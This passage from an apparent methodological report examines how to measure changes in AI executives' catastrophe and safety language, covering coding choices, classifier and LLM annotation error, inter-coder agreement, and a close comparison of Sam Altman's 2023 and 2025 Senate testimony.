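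Counting news articles can overstate how often an executive warns of catastrophe, because many articles may repeat the same warning. An executive might give 40 interviews in a year and warn of catastrophe in ten. If one striking warning appears in 200 articles, the other nine appear in two each, and the 30 interviews without a warning produce three articles each, then 218 of 308 articles, or 71%, contain a warning, although he gave one in only 25% of his interviews.

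The next year he gives 40 interviews with the same mix, but none of his lines is widely repeated and each warning produces two articles. Now 20 of 110 articles, or 18%, contain a warning. An analyst working from the news would report that he was talking about catastrophe much less often, although his language hadn't changed.

Deleting duplicate articles doesn't solve this. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies from the 15,539 articles they retrieved, some republished stories and some duplicates from overlapping searches. But if two hundred reporters each wrote a new story around the same quotation, all two hundred stories would remain.

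News reports also reprint old quotations. Gizmodo's 2026 article on executives' softer tone about jobs quotes Altman's 2015 line about helping people destroy jobs in its subtitle. A program that sorted quotations by publication date would assign the line to 2026 and count it as new evidence of the harsh tone that the article describes as fading. The article also describes a "singular message" from technology executives since late 2022 that AI was coming for people's jobs, a description that is hard to reconcile with Altman's reassurances in 2024.

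A few people can strongly influence which remarks survive. Earlier research reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space given to such experts in the United States and Britain. In a separate sample of 3,098 articles, one reporter had written more than 200. If a reporter like that moves to a different subject, the whole industry's language may appear to change.

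Opinion pages avoid some of this because contributors write their own text. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31, people from companies wrote 15, and the two groups wrote another four together. Editors still decide whose pieces appear, and the researchers suggest that editors favour confident experts. The three coders divided the texts among themselves, so differences between coders could affect the trend.

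News reports are more useful for finding speeches and interviews than for counting them. A researcher can trace each quotation to the interview it came from, code the full transcript once and date it by when the executive spoke. This would still miss dull interviews that no reporter covered, so the researcher also needs to search podcast feeds, conference programmes and official transcripts.

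## How far can coding choices create a trend?

Even with a complete set of transcripts, a researcher can find a rising, falling or flat trend in the same texts, depending on how they are coded. Suppose a chief executive publishes a 1,000-word essay containing ten sentences about risk and, years later, a 10,000-word essay containing 40. The number of risk sentences quadruples, but the rate falls from ten per 1,000 words to four, and a yes-or-no code, which records only whether a text mentions risk, shows no change.

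All three figures are correct. The count measures how many warnings the executive has published, and the rate measures how much of his writing he gives to them. The rate is better for measuring the balance between catastrophe and abundance, provided the analyst chooses it before seeing the results. Publishing the length of every text takes little effort and lets other people redo the calculation.

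Text length also affects the yes-or-no code. If any 1,000 words have a 10% chance of containing a warning, a 1,000-word text will be coded "yes" 10% of the time and a 10,000-word text about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An executive who moves from short posts to long podcasts will therefore seem to mention danger in a growing share of appearances. Cutting every text into passages of equal length before coding removes the problem.

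Standard wording that a company repeats in every document can also change the measured trend. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) measured the tone of American companies' annual reports but left out the exhibits at the back. After a 2002 law on corporate fraud, those exhibits included a certificate containing the words "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud". Including the certificates would have made companies appear gloomier just after the law passed. An AI company that starts ending each post with the same paragraph about responsible development would create a similar jump in safety language, so it makes sense to count repeated passages only once.

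### Words that mean something else

Loughran and McDonald mainly criticized the list of negative words that finance researchers had been using, a general list that Harvard researchers had compiled for psychology and sociology. In 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008, 73.8% of the occurrences it counted as negative were of words that aren't usually negative in business. These included "tax", "cost" and "liability", as well as "vice", which often appeared only as part of the title "vice-president".

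Words like "tax" mostly add noise, since nearly every company pays tax. Loughran and McDonald worried more about words like "cancer" and "mine", which are common in particular industries and can make a drug company look troubled when it is only describing its business. In a study of AI leaders, a promise that AI will cure cancer is abundance language, but the word "cancer" would add to the speaker's negative score on the Harvard list. To fix this kind of problem, Loughran and McDonald built a new list of 2,337 words based on how companies used them.

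A better list of terms can't resolve the ambiguity of "safety", however, because AI companies use the word for preventing extinction, protecting children from harmful chatbots and making products reliable. Suppose an executive mentions safety ten times in one year, always about loss of control. A few years later he mentions it 20 times in the same amount of text, ten times about children, six about reliability and four about loss of control. The count has doubled, but mentions concerning loss of control have fallen by 60%. The Financial Times count of risk terms could have the same problem. The easiest check is to read a random sample of the hits from each year and record which meaning the speaker intended.

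Words can also become weaker while still referring to the same subject. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* tracks Loughran and McDonald's own list over time using word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it. The list's negative words became less negative in annual reports over the years, so the same number of them signals less bad news in a later report than in an earlier one.

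Measuring word choice may itself cause some of this drift. Companies know that investment firms use such word lists to scan their documents. According to Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, executives at a Canadian insurer told a trade editor that they ran their texts through software and replaced any listed negative word with an unlisted synonym. If journalists published yearly rankings of which AI company used the most catastrophe words, press officers could easily do the same.

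Hassan and colleagues note that executives in general have also gradually adopted more optimistic vocabulary on earnings calls, and that economists can usually deal with this by subtracting each period's average. Researchers studying change over time can't do that, because the change in the average is what they want to measure. They could instead compare AI leaders with executives in other industries, and count only the change that exceeds the general trend.

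Weighting words can also distort a trend. Loughran and McDonald used a common formula that gives less weight to a word the more documents contain it, multiplying by log(*N* ÷ *d*), where *N* is the number of documents and *d* the number containing the word. This makes sense for a word like "loss", which appeared in more than 90% of their reports. But if an analyst of AI leaders recalculated the weights every year and "extinction" spread from 10% of texts to 90%, its weight would fall from 2.3 to about 0.1, and the score could drop even as the word became more common. Using one set of weights for the whole period avoids this.

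### Denials and jokes

Most word lists ignore grammar. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, point out that one popular list counts "trump" as a positive word, so "Trump is bad" scores as neutral while "Hillary is bad" scores as negative. On that list, an executive who began mentioning Trump by name after January 2017 would have scored as more positive even if their tone had not changed.

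For AI leaders, the bigger problem is that a word count doesn't distinguish warnings of extinction from denials of it. An executive might warn of extinction ten times in one year and deny the risk twice, for 12 mentions. In a later year, because interviewers keep asking, he might warn of it four times and deny it 16 times, for 20 mentions. A word count would show his mentions of extinction rising by two-thirds, although he warned of it less than half as often.

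The effect of negation seems to depend on the material. Hassan and colleagues found that negation was rare on earnings calls and had a negligible effect when averaged over a whole call. Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020), in *Measuring News Sentiment*, found that accounting for negation made their scores of economic news more accurate. Loughran and McDonald observed that companies often negate positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely negative ones ("not downgraded"). Interviewers ask about extinction directly and people answer yes or no, so negation is probably a larger source of error here than on an earnings call.

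Irony is even harder to code. Altman used the language of mass death to mock Anthropic's warnings when he compared its product announcement to a bomb threat. A coder can handle both problems by recording the speaker's stance separately from the subject, with separate labels for asserting a danger, denying it, reporting someone else's view and joking. Readers who disagree about the jokes can then exclude them and check whether the trend remains.

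### When the errors change

Every automatic method makes mistakes, whether it's a word list or a language model, and a simple formula shows what they do to a trend. Sensitivity is the share of real catastrophe sentences that the method catches. Specificity is the share of all other sentences that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of catastrophe sentences is *p*, then:

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

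If *p* is 5%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%, then in every 100 sentences the method correctly flags an average of 4.5 of the five real cases and wrongly flags 4.75 of the other 95. It therefore reports a share of 9.25%, and more than half of the sentences it flags are false alarms. If specificity then falls to 90%, the false alarms double to 9.5 and the reported share rises to 14%. Catastrophe language appears to have grown by half, although its true share is still 5%.

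Specificity could fall for ordinary reasons. A classifier tuned on essays from 2015 might learn to treat "attack" and "threat" as signs of danger from AI, and then wrongly flag 2026 advertisements for models that find security flaws.

Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the later period this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. The correction works only with up-to-date error rates. An analyst who measured specificity only on the early texts and kept using 95% would make matters worse.

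| Period | True share | Specificity | Observed share | Corrected with current error rates | Corrected with early error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 95% | 9.25% | 5% | 5% |
| Late | 5% | 90% | 14% | 5% | 10.6% |

With the outdated figure, catastrophe language seems to double. Researchers therefore need to hand-code a new, fairly large sample from each period. With 200 sentences that contain no catastrophe language, a specificity estimate of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 8.4%. With 1,000 such sentences, the range narrows to roughly 3.5% to 6.5%.

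But if the error rates stay constant, they can only make a real change look smaller. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true rise of ten points is measured as 8.5 points. This may be why many researchers assume that classification errors lead them to understate effects, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that this assumption is often wrong.

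One paper tested Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores online comments for toxicity, on 448,000 comments that people had already coded. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it was more likely to call a comment toxic by mistake if the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. Its labels showed a small negative link between a comment's likes and its toxicity, which disappeared when the human labels were used. The paper also reviewed 48 studies that had used trained classifiers on text. Although 85% reported how accurate the classifier was, only one corrected its results for the errors.

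### How well do coders agree?

Human coders make errors too, and Krippendorff's alpha is the usual check on them. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

In a hypothetical example, two coders read the same 20 sentences. Both mark two as catastrophe language, both leave 16 unmarked, and they disagree on the other two. Observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. Expected disagreement is the chance that two decisions drawn at random from their combined 40 would differ. Six of the 40 are "catastrophe" and 34 are "not", so that chance is 2 × (6 ÷ 40) × (34 ÷ 39), or about 0.26. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.26), or about 0.62.

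If the coders had instead agreed on nine catastrophe sentences and nine others, and split on two, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but alpha would have been about 0.8. Alpha can therefore fall over the years because executives talk about catastrophe less often, even if the coders are just as careful. Alpha is also unstable when a category is rare. In the example with an alpha of 0.62, it drops to 0.33 if one coder changes his mind about one of the two sentences that both had coded as catastrophe.

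Real data show the same pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each coded 100 texts from 14 political science studies. In four of those studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but their alpha was below 0.45. A study of AI leaders should report raw agreement and the frequency of each category alongside alpha, separately for early and late texts.

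A high alpha doesn't rule out an artificial trend, because two coders who grow stricter at the same pace will still agree. This is another reason to shuffle the texts before coding. Keyword counting is perfectly repeatable, but it still treats a denial of risk as a warning.

Disagreement between coders is often caused by vague rules. For one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and their own agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A team that sharpens its codebook halfway through a project has to recode the earlier texts, or the effect of the new rules will look like a change in what executives said.

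### Language models as coders

Language models can process a decade of transcripts in hours, and they handle negation far better than word lists do. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Reads between the Lines to Discover Corporate Risk* (2023) describes a test by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev on nearly 70,000 earnings calls. They had ChatGPT summarise what each call revealed about political, climate and AI risk, and measured risk by the length of the summary relative to the call. For political and climate risk, this measure explained later swings in the company's share price better than keyword counts did.

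But a model can label texts accurately on average and still get a comparison wrong. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this happens. They took 37 coding tasks from published research and had 18 models label the texts under several versions of the instructions, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, once with human labels and again with the models' labels. A study of trends makes the same kind of comparison, between essays from before and after ChatGPT.

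The most capable models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. GPT-4o did best, but its labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. When they showed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by about 40% on average.

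Error rates ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for ideology and framing with some models. Deciding whether a sentence counts as catastrophe language is probably closer to judging ideology and framing than to detecting humour. Even a 93% score on a standard accuracy measure came with wrong conclusions half the time on one task.

Baumann and colleagues also found that a dishonest researcher could choose among their models and prompt wordings to produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. This was still possible for about 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models. Few researchers would cheat so deliberately, but trying four prompts and keeping the one that gives "sensible" results is a milder version of the same thing.

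These figures probably overstate the danger today, partly because the models date from 2025 or earlier. A conclusion also counted as wrong if the result was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance with the human labels but just outside it with the model's, and errors were most common near that threshold. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, so their 31% doesn't show how much better a second team of people would have done.

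Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between human and model coding is now small. They gave 13 models the codebooks they had used themselves. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha among the three human coders was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, human agreement fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had difficulty with the same texts as the people did. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% when they disagreed.

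The three coders had no training or practice round, so a professional team would have set a higher standard. Both studies can still be right, because Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement text by text, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether the errors changed a comparison between groups. A model could match people on nine sentences out of ten and still distort a trend if its mistakes fell mostly in the later years.

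Hindsight is one reason coding choices might create a trend. A recent model's training data probably includes Altman's famous essays and a decade of commentary on them, which may affect its labels for his sentences. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev guarded against this by repeating their test on calls held after the model's training data ended, but nobody can do that for essays from 2015. Removing names and dates before coding should help, though a model may still recognise a well-known line.

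Sensitivity to prompt wording is easier to deal with. *What Is Actually Being Annotated? (2026)* proposes measuring how stable a model's labels are across prompts that mean the same thing, then taking the majority label. This removes random variation but not a bias that all the prompts share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing (2026)* points out that different models often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might hope.

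### Correcting a model with a hand-coded sample

The most promising remedy is to let a model label everything, have people code a random sample, and use the difference to correct the total. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, explain the version that most of these methods share. For each sentence in the human sample:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) ÷ chance of selection

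Sentences outside the sample keep the model's label. Averaging all the corrected labels gives the estimate.

Suppose, for example, that a model labels 10,000 sentences from one year and flags 14% as catastrophe language. People then code 200 of those sentences, picked at random. In this sample the model flagged 32 sentences (16%) and the people marked 13 (6.5%), so the model overcounts by 9.5 points. Subtracting that from 14% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. This is lower than the people's 6.5% because the model flagged more of the sample than of the full year, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more alarming sentences than the year as a whole. Because the sample is random, the correction removes the model's bias on average, whatever caused it. Repeating the exercise for every year accounts for error rates that change over time.

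Researchers disagree about how much model labels add once they have a sample labeled by humans. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for a simple mixture of human and model labels. Correction methods also reduced false differences, but they could raise the share of real differences they missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

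Wang and Li got a better result with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a sentence is opinion, and kept those instead of rounding them to a single label. They tested three models on three collections of texts about news, hate speech and protests. One correction used the human sample to estimate how much weight to give the model's output. It beat the human sample alone in all nine combinations of model and collection.

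In the protest data, however, the uncorrected labels came closer to the right answer than the corrected ones for all three models. Correction removes bias but adds some random error, so it isn't worthwhile when the bias is small. But a researcher has to code a sample by hand to know whether the bias is small. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation (2026)* lists ready-made software for these corrections, so the human coding is most of the work. That work is manageable in a study of AI leaders, because two people could code a few dozen essays in full and use a model only for the podcasts.

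None of these corrections helps with sentences that have no correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, by counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 40 of 1,000 sentences are clearly catastrophe language and another 30 could go either way, the share is between 4% and 7%. In a later year with 25 clear cases and 30 ambiguous ones out of 1,000, the share would be between 2.5% and 5.5%. The two ranges overlap, so the apparent fall depends on how the coders treat the ambiguous sentences.

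### Trying many codebooks

Chan and colleagues used 37 scores from existing word lists to measure the tone of 2.2 million *New York Times* articles, and tested the same hypothesis about news and presidential approval with each score. They could have reported a wide variety of conclusions, depending on which score they chose. They advise researchers not to test one hypothesis with several word lists, because of the temptation to publish only the one that gave the desired result.

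Publishing all of the results removes that temptation. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, drops combinations that make no sense, runs the rest and reports the full range of results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for a study that found news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. The original researchers counted an article if it contained any of four words, such as "china" or "beijing", at least once. Linde and colleagues also tried two words instead of four, ten matches instead of one, and alternatives for four other decisions, which made 144 combinations. Some failed to run, but every estimate they obtained was in the same direction as the original. Nearly all the uncertain estimates came from requiring ten matches and measuring trade by exports.

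There was less support for another published finding, that schoolchildren are more likely to be friends if they are similarly kind and helpful. Only 47 of 324 combinations clearly supported it, and 41 of those used the original study's measure of similarity, the plain difference between two children's scores. When Linde and colleagues squared the difference instead, almost no combinations clearly supported the finding.

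A small multiverse for AI leaders' statements might combine two definitions of catastrophe (with and without cyberattacks), two treatments of denials (counted or dropped), three measures (rate per 1,000 words, share of sentences, share of equal-length passages) and three coders (people and two language models). That makes 36 trends from one set of texts. A researcher using a scoring system like Pérez-Urbina's could also vary the weights. The researcher would report how many of the 36 trends fall, how steeply, and which decision changes the results most. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the list in advance, since researchers can also steer the result by choosing what goes into the multiverse.

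Because all 36 results would come from the same texts, they would not be separate pieces of evidence, and finding a fall in 27 of them would not mean a 75% chance that the trend is real. The exercise would still show which contrasts depend heavily on coding choices. Almost any reasonable codebook would show less catastrophe language in *The Intelligence Age* than in Altman's 2015 essay. Amodei's 2026 essay calling for a slowdown is a harder case because it mixes promises with warnings. Whether it counts as more alarmed than his earlier writing could depend on the measure and on whether the coder treats a call for slower development as catastrophe language or safety language.

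## Can a change of audience look like a change of mind?

A study can code every statement accurately and still mistake a change of audience for a change of mind. In May 2023 Altman suggested to United States senators that the government license the most capable AI models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". The two committees had called their hearings for different reasons and asked him different questions, so the setting may explain part of the contrast.

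The first hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", took place on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. According to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman said in his spoken opening that AI could improve nearly every aspect of people's lives but also created "serious risks". He called government intervention "critical" as models became more powerful, and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain capability threshold.

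The second hearing, on 8 May 2025, was about "Winning the AI Race". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited record of it. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, opened by attacking European regulation. Altman had submitted a written statement but told the senators that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script. He talked about ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a huge data centre in Texas and his childhood in St Louis, where he stayed up all night learning to program. He expected a decade of "abundant intelligence and abundant energy".

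Altman used the words "risks" and "safety" ten times in the roughly 670 words of his 2023 opening, or about 15 times per 1,000 words. He used neither in his 2025 opening, which was longer. A count of safety language would show a sharp drop, but a count of catastrophe language would show no change, because he didn't mention extinction, loss of control or mass death in either opening.

### His policy changed more clearly than his stated fears

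In 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted independent audits, "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI and wasn't needed for what models could do then, and he opposed a six-month pause in development.

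Two years later Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Few people would defend a process described as heavy-handed, so the reply is weak evidence by itself. Lima-Strong summarises it as a rejection of proposals that would require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. At the same hearing Altman called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

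Altman's other answers are better evidence of a change of mind. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, needed to set standards. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." All four answered the same question in the same room, so the occasion doesn't explain why he was the least keen. In 2023, when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI should have its own agency, Altman said yes, while the other company executive present, IBM's Christina Montgomery, said she didn't think so.

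Altman also complained in 2025 that European users had to wait for new models because of a "long process before a model can go out". The tests he proposed in 2023 would have been part of such a process.

Altman explained the change himself when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said it wasn't, and that "some policy is good", but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned how the world works. If we take his answer at face value, he had changed his mind about regulation. We can't infer from this how dangerous he thought AI was, because he could have lost confidence in the people who would regulate it while fearing the technology as much as ever.

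The two positions aren't strictly contradictory either, since someone could want licences for a few future systems and still oppose prior approval for AI in general. But Altman didn't raise licensing again in 2025, and he asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". His public position on policy very probably moved by more than the change of committee can explain.

What he said about risk is harder to compare, because the senators asked about it so differently.

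| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy he raised in his opening | Licensing and testing above a capability threshold | Investment in infrastructure |
| Policy he supported when asked | A licensing agency, required tests and audits | "Some policy"; one light-touch federal framework |
| Risk he raised in his opening | "Serious risks", outweighed so far by the benefits | None |
| Risk he described when asked | "Significant harm to the world"; manipulation of voters | Fast changes to jobs; a need for "humility and some caution" |
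| Risk he added beyond the question | More capable systems, "maybe not super far" away | Emotional reliance on chatbots; privacy |

### Who brought up the danger?

Blumenthal read Altman his own 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. When he asked for Altman's "biggest nightmare", Altman talked about jobs and said he was optimistic about them. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman addressed this only after Blumenthal invited him to respond. He said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

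Only Blumenthal mentioned humanity's survival in that exchange, and he was quoting Altman from eight years earlier. A program that searched the whole transcript would find the quotation and might record it as something Altman said in 2023, while a coder who read only Altman's answers would find a much vaguer warning. Neither result reliably shows how worried he was, because two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

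In 2025 nobody asked Altman about his worst fear. Senator John Fetterman came closest when he mentioned that some people were worried and asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will one day improve itself faster than people can follow. Altman said he was "incredibly excited" but also cautious, and felt "small next to it". He might have given a darker answer if someone had asked Blumenthal's question again.

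Statements that a speaker volunteers are more useful here, because the questioner has less influence over them. Near the end of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal asked whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were good principles. Altman agreed, then added that the senators had spent most of the day on current risks and should also discuss what to do about more capable systems. In 2025 he asked Senator Bernie Moreno if he could say one more thing, and warned that people were starting to rely on AI for emotional support. He later raised the privacy of people who confide in chatbots. His volunteered remarks had shifted from powerful future systems to the people using ChatGPT. This is the best sign in the two hearings that severe risks had become less prominent in what he chose to say, but the evidence is only a handful of sentences.

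Only one senator, Amy Klobuchar, questioned him at both hearings, and she asked about fake content both times. In 2023 he was "quite concerned" about its effect on elections, and in 2025 he called deepfakes "a big issue" that was "coming quickly". His level of concern hardly changed between these two answers, which are the closest the hearings came to a repeated question.

Researchers could label each coded statement as volunteered, as an answer to an open question, or as agreement with something the questioner had already said. Altman's yes when Graham asked if he agreed that AI tools should be licensed was agreement, and so was his use of "disastrous". He volunteered his licensing proposal in his 2023 opening statement. A trend that appears only in the agreements may reflect a change in what senators asked more than a change in Altman's views.

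The labelling needs care because transcripts contain mistakes. In the 2025 transcript, a long question that seems to come from Senator Todd Young appears under Cruz's name. A hearing also produces several texts. In 2023 Altman submitted a 13-page written statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He also gave a separate spoken opening, answered the senators' questions in person and later answered more in writing. An analyst should decide in advance which kinds of text to include and apply that choice to every hearing.

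Executives may also speak differently to legislators in private and in public. At a 2025 committee hearing, Senator Gary Peters recalled Altman telling him in his office the year before that upwards of 70% of jobs could be "limited" (probably a transcription error for "eliminated") by AI. Altman replied that the change could be unusually fast and that the best preparation was to give people the tools early. If Peters remembered correctly, Altman was blunter in the private meeting than at the hearing.

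### Amodei's speech and essay

Altman was addressing senators both times, but Amodei's two most contrasting texts from that period have much less in common. His speech about safeguards at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 has the lowest score on Pérez-Urbina's scale. The other text is *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI.

Amodei chose his own subject for the essay, but the speech was on a subject set by the summit's organisers. The odds he gave for catastrophe barely moved between 2023 and 2025, even though his language changed a great deal.

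Two texts like these can't show how much of the swing came from the occasion and how much from the year between them, because the texts differ in both. Amodei's January 2026 warning helps separate the two effects because, like *Machines of Loving Grace*, it was a long essay for general readers. The setting was roughly the same for both essays, but his emphasis moved towards danger. Anyone who compared only the speech with the first essay would have concluded that he was becoming more optimistic.

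### How the mix of audiences changes an average

With more texts, researchers can calculate how much of a trend comes from changes in the audience mix. For example, an executive might mention risk 12 times per 1,000 words to safety audiences, such as summits on AI safety, and twice per 1,000 words to everyone else. If 60% of his words are for safety audiences, his overall rate is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 mentions per 1,000 words. If that share falls to 20% a few years later, his overall rate falls to 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, even though he mentions risk to each audience as often as before.

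The overall rate can fall even if he becomes more outspoken with every audience. Suppose his rate rises to 14 with safety audiences and 2.5 with others.

| | Share of words, early | Share of words, late | Rate, early | Rate, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audiences | 60% | 20% | 12 | 14 |
| Other audiences | 40% | 80% | 2 | 2.5 |
| All audiences | 100% | 100% | 8 | 4.8 |

His overall rate still falls by 3.2, from 8 to 4.8. A standard formula divides that fall into two parts:

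change in overall rate = sum of (average share × change in rate) + sum of (average rate × change in share)

Each sum runs over the audiences, and each average is halfway between the early and late values. The first part is the change within settings. Safety audiences have an average share of 40% and their rate rises by 2, while the others have an average share of 60% and their rate rises by 0.5, so this part is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +1.1. The second part is the effect of the changing mix of audiences. Safety audiences have an average rate of 13 and their share falls by 40 percentage points, while the others have an average rate of 2.25 and their share rises by the same amount, so this part is 13 × (−0.4) + 2.25 × 0.4 = −4.3. The total change is −3.2.

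Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice between the early and late shares. The change within settings would be +1.4 with the early shares and +0.8 with the late shares. Either figure is defensible, and their average is +1.1.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines an audience. If "legislators" is one category, Altman's two Senate hearings belong together, and the disappearance of "risks" and "safety" from his opening is a change within a setting. If hearings about rules and hearings about competition are separate categories, the same disappearance is entirely a change in the mix of settings. Very fine categories can explain away any trend, since no two occasions are identical, but very broad ones can still mistake a change of audience for a change of mind. Analysts will be less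 tempted to choose categories that give a convenient answer if they define them before looking at the rates and base them on facts that don't depend on the speech, such as who organised the event and its published title.

### OpenAI's general and academic readers

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* is the only long-running study in this literature to separate audiences, and it covers a company, OpenAI. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois examined what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They gathered 424 articles for general readers from the news and research sections of its website and reviewed 180 publications for academic readers, most of them research papers.

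The researchers grouped related words into 75 concepts, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and counted each concept by year in both collections. Software then grouped short phrases with similar meanings, and the researchers named the groups. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word. At least two of them reviewed ambiguous cases, but they report no figure for intercoder reliability.

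The two collections followed different trends, which a single combined series would have hidden. On the website, mentions of safety rose about fivefold in 2023 and 2024, reaching a peak of 687 in 2024. That year the website also mentioned risk 386 times and ethics only seven times. The publications mentioned safety and risk fairly consistently, with spikes in 2019 and 2023.

The rise on the website is less certain than it looks, because Wilfley and colleagues counted mentions per year without dividing by the number of words. OpenAI was also publishing more about safety, tagging two news articles "Safety" in 2022 and 13 in 2023.

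The clearest contrast between audiences in Wilfley and colleagues' study is in how often OpenAI mentioned ethics. Some form of the word appeared in 3.8% of its website articles and 17.2% of its publications. The researchers think that academic readers expect some reference to ethics and that outside co-authors encourage it. Two of the three publications that mentioned ethics most often had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

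Text length could also explain the gap. If a text the length of a website article has a 3.8% chance of containing the word, a text five times as long has a chance of about 18% (1 − 0.962⁵). Research papers are often at least five times as long as company posts. Counting mentions per 1,000 words would show whether the audience makes any difference.

Whatever the cause, the gap is large enough to distort a trend that combines articles and papers. If OpenAI published equal numbers of both in one year, about 10.5% of its texts would mention ethics. If it later published nine articles for every paper, the figure would fall to about 5%, even though neither kind of text had changed.

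The study also shows a danger in using a company's own labels to define settings. OpenAI first tagged *Planning for AGI and beyond* "Safety & Alignment" and later just "Safety". Wilfley and colleagues found the earlier tag in an internet archive. A researcher who relied on today's website would sort 2023 texts by categories that OpenAI chose later.

Their results concern OpenAI's vocabulary, and most of the texts can't be attributed to Altman. But their basic design would suit a study of AI leaders. Researchers have used a similar design to compare an oil company's scientific papers with its newspaper advertisements.

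### Ways to compare like with like

The simplest way to control for audience is to compare the same speaker at the same kind of event in different years. Ideally, the questions would be the same too. Asking Altman about his worst fear every year would produce a more useful record than dozens of unrelated podcasts. Pichai's speeches at successive AI summits are reasonably comparable, although the purpose of those summits changed.

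Matching can also help compare speakers. Amodei testified before the same Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). A difference between their opening statements would be less likely to be due to the setting than a difference between an essay by one and an interview with the other. But matching discards most of the record, and a leader may have only two or three matched texts in a decade.

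Fixed weights keep more of it. The analyst calculates a rate for each audience, then combines the rates using the same audience shares every year. In the example above, shares of 40% and 60% give an overall rate of 6.0 in the early period and 7.1 in the late one, a rise of 1.1.

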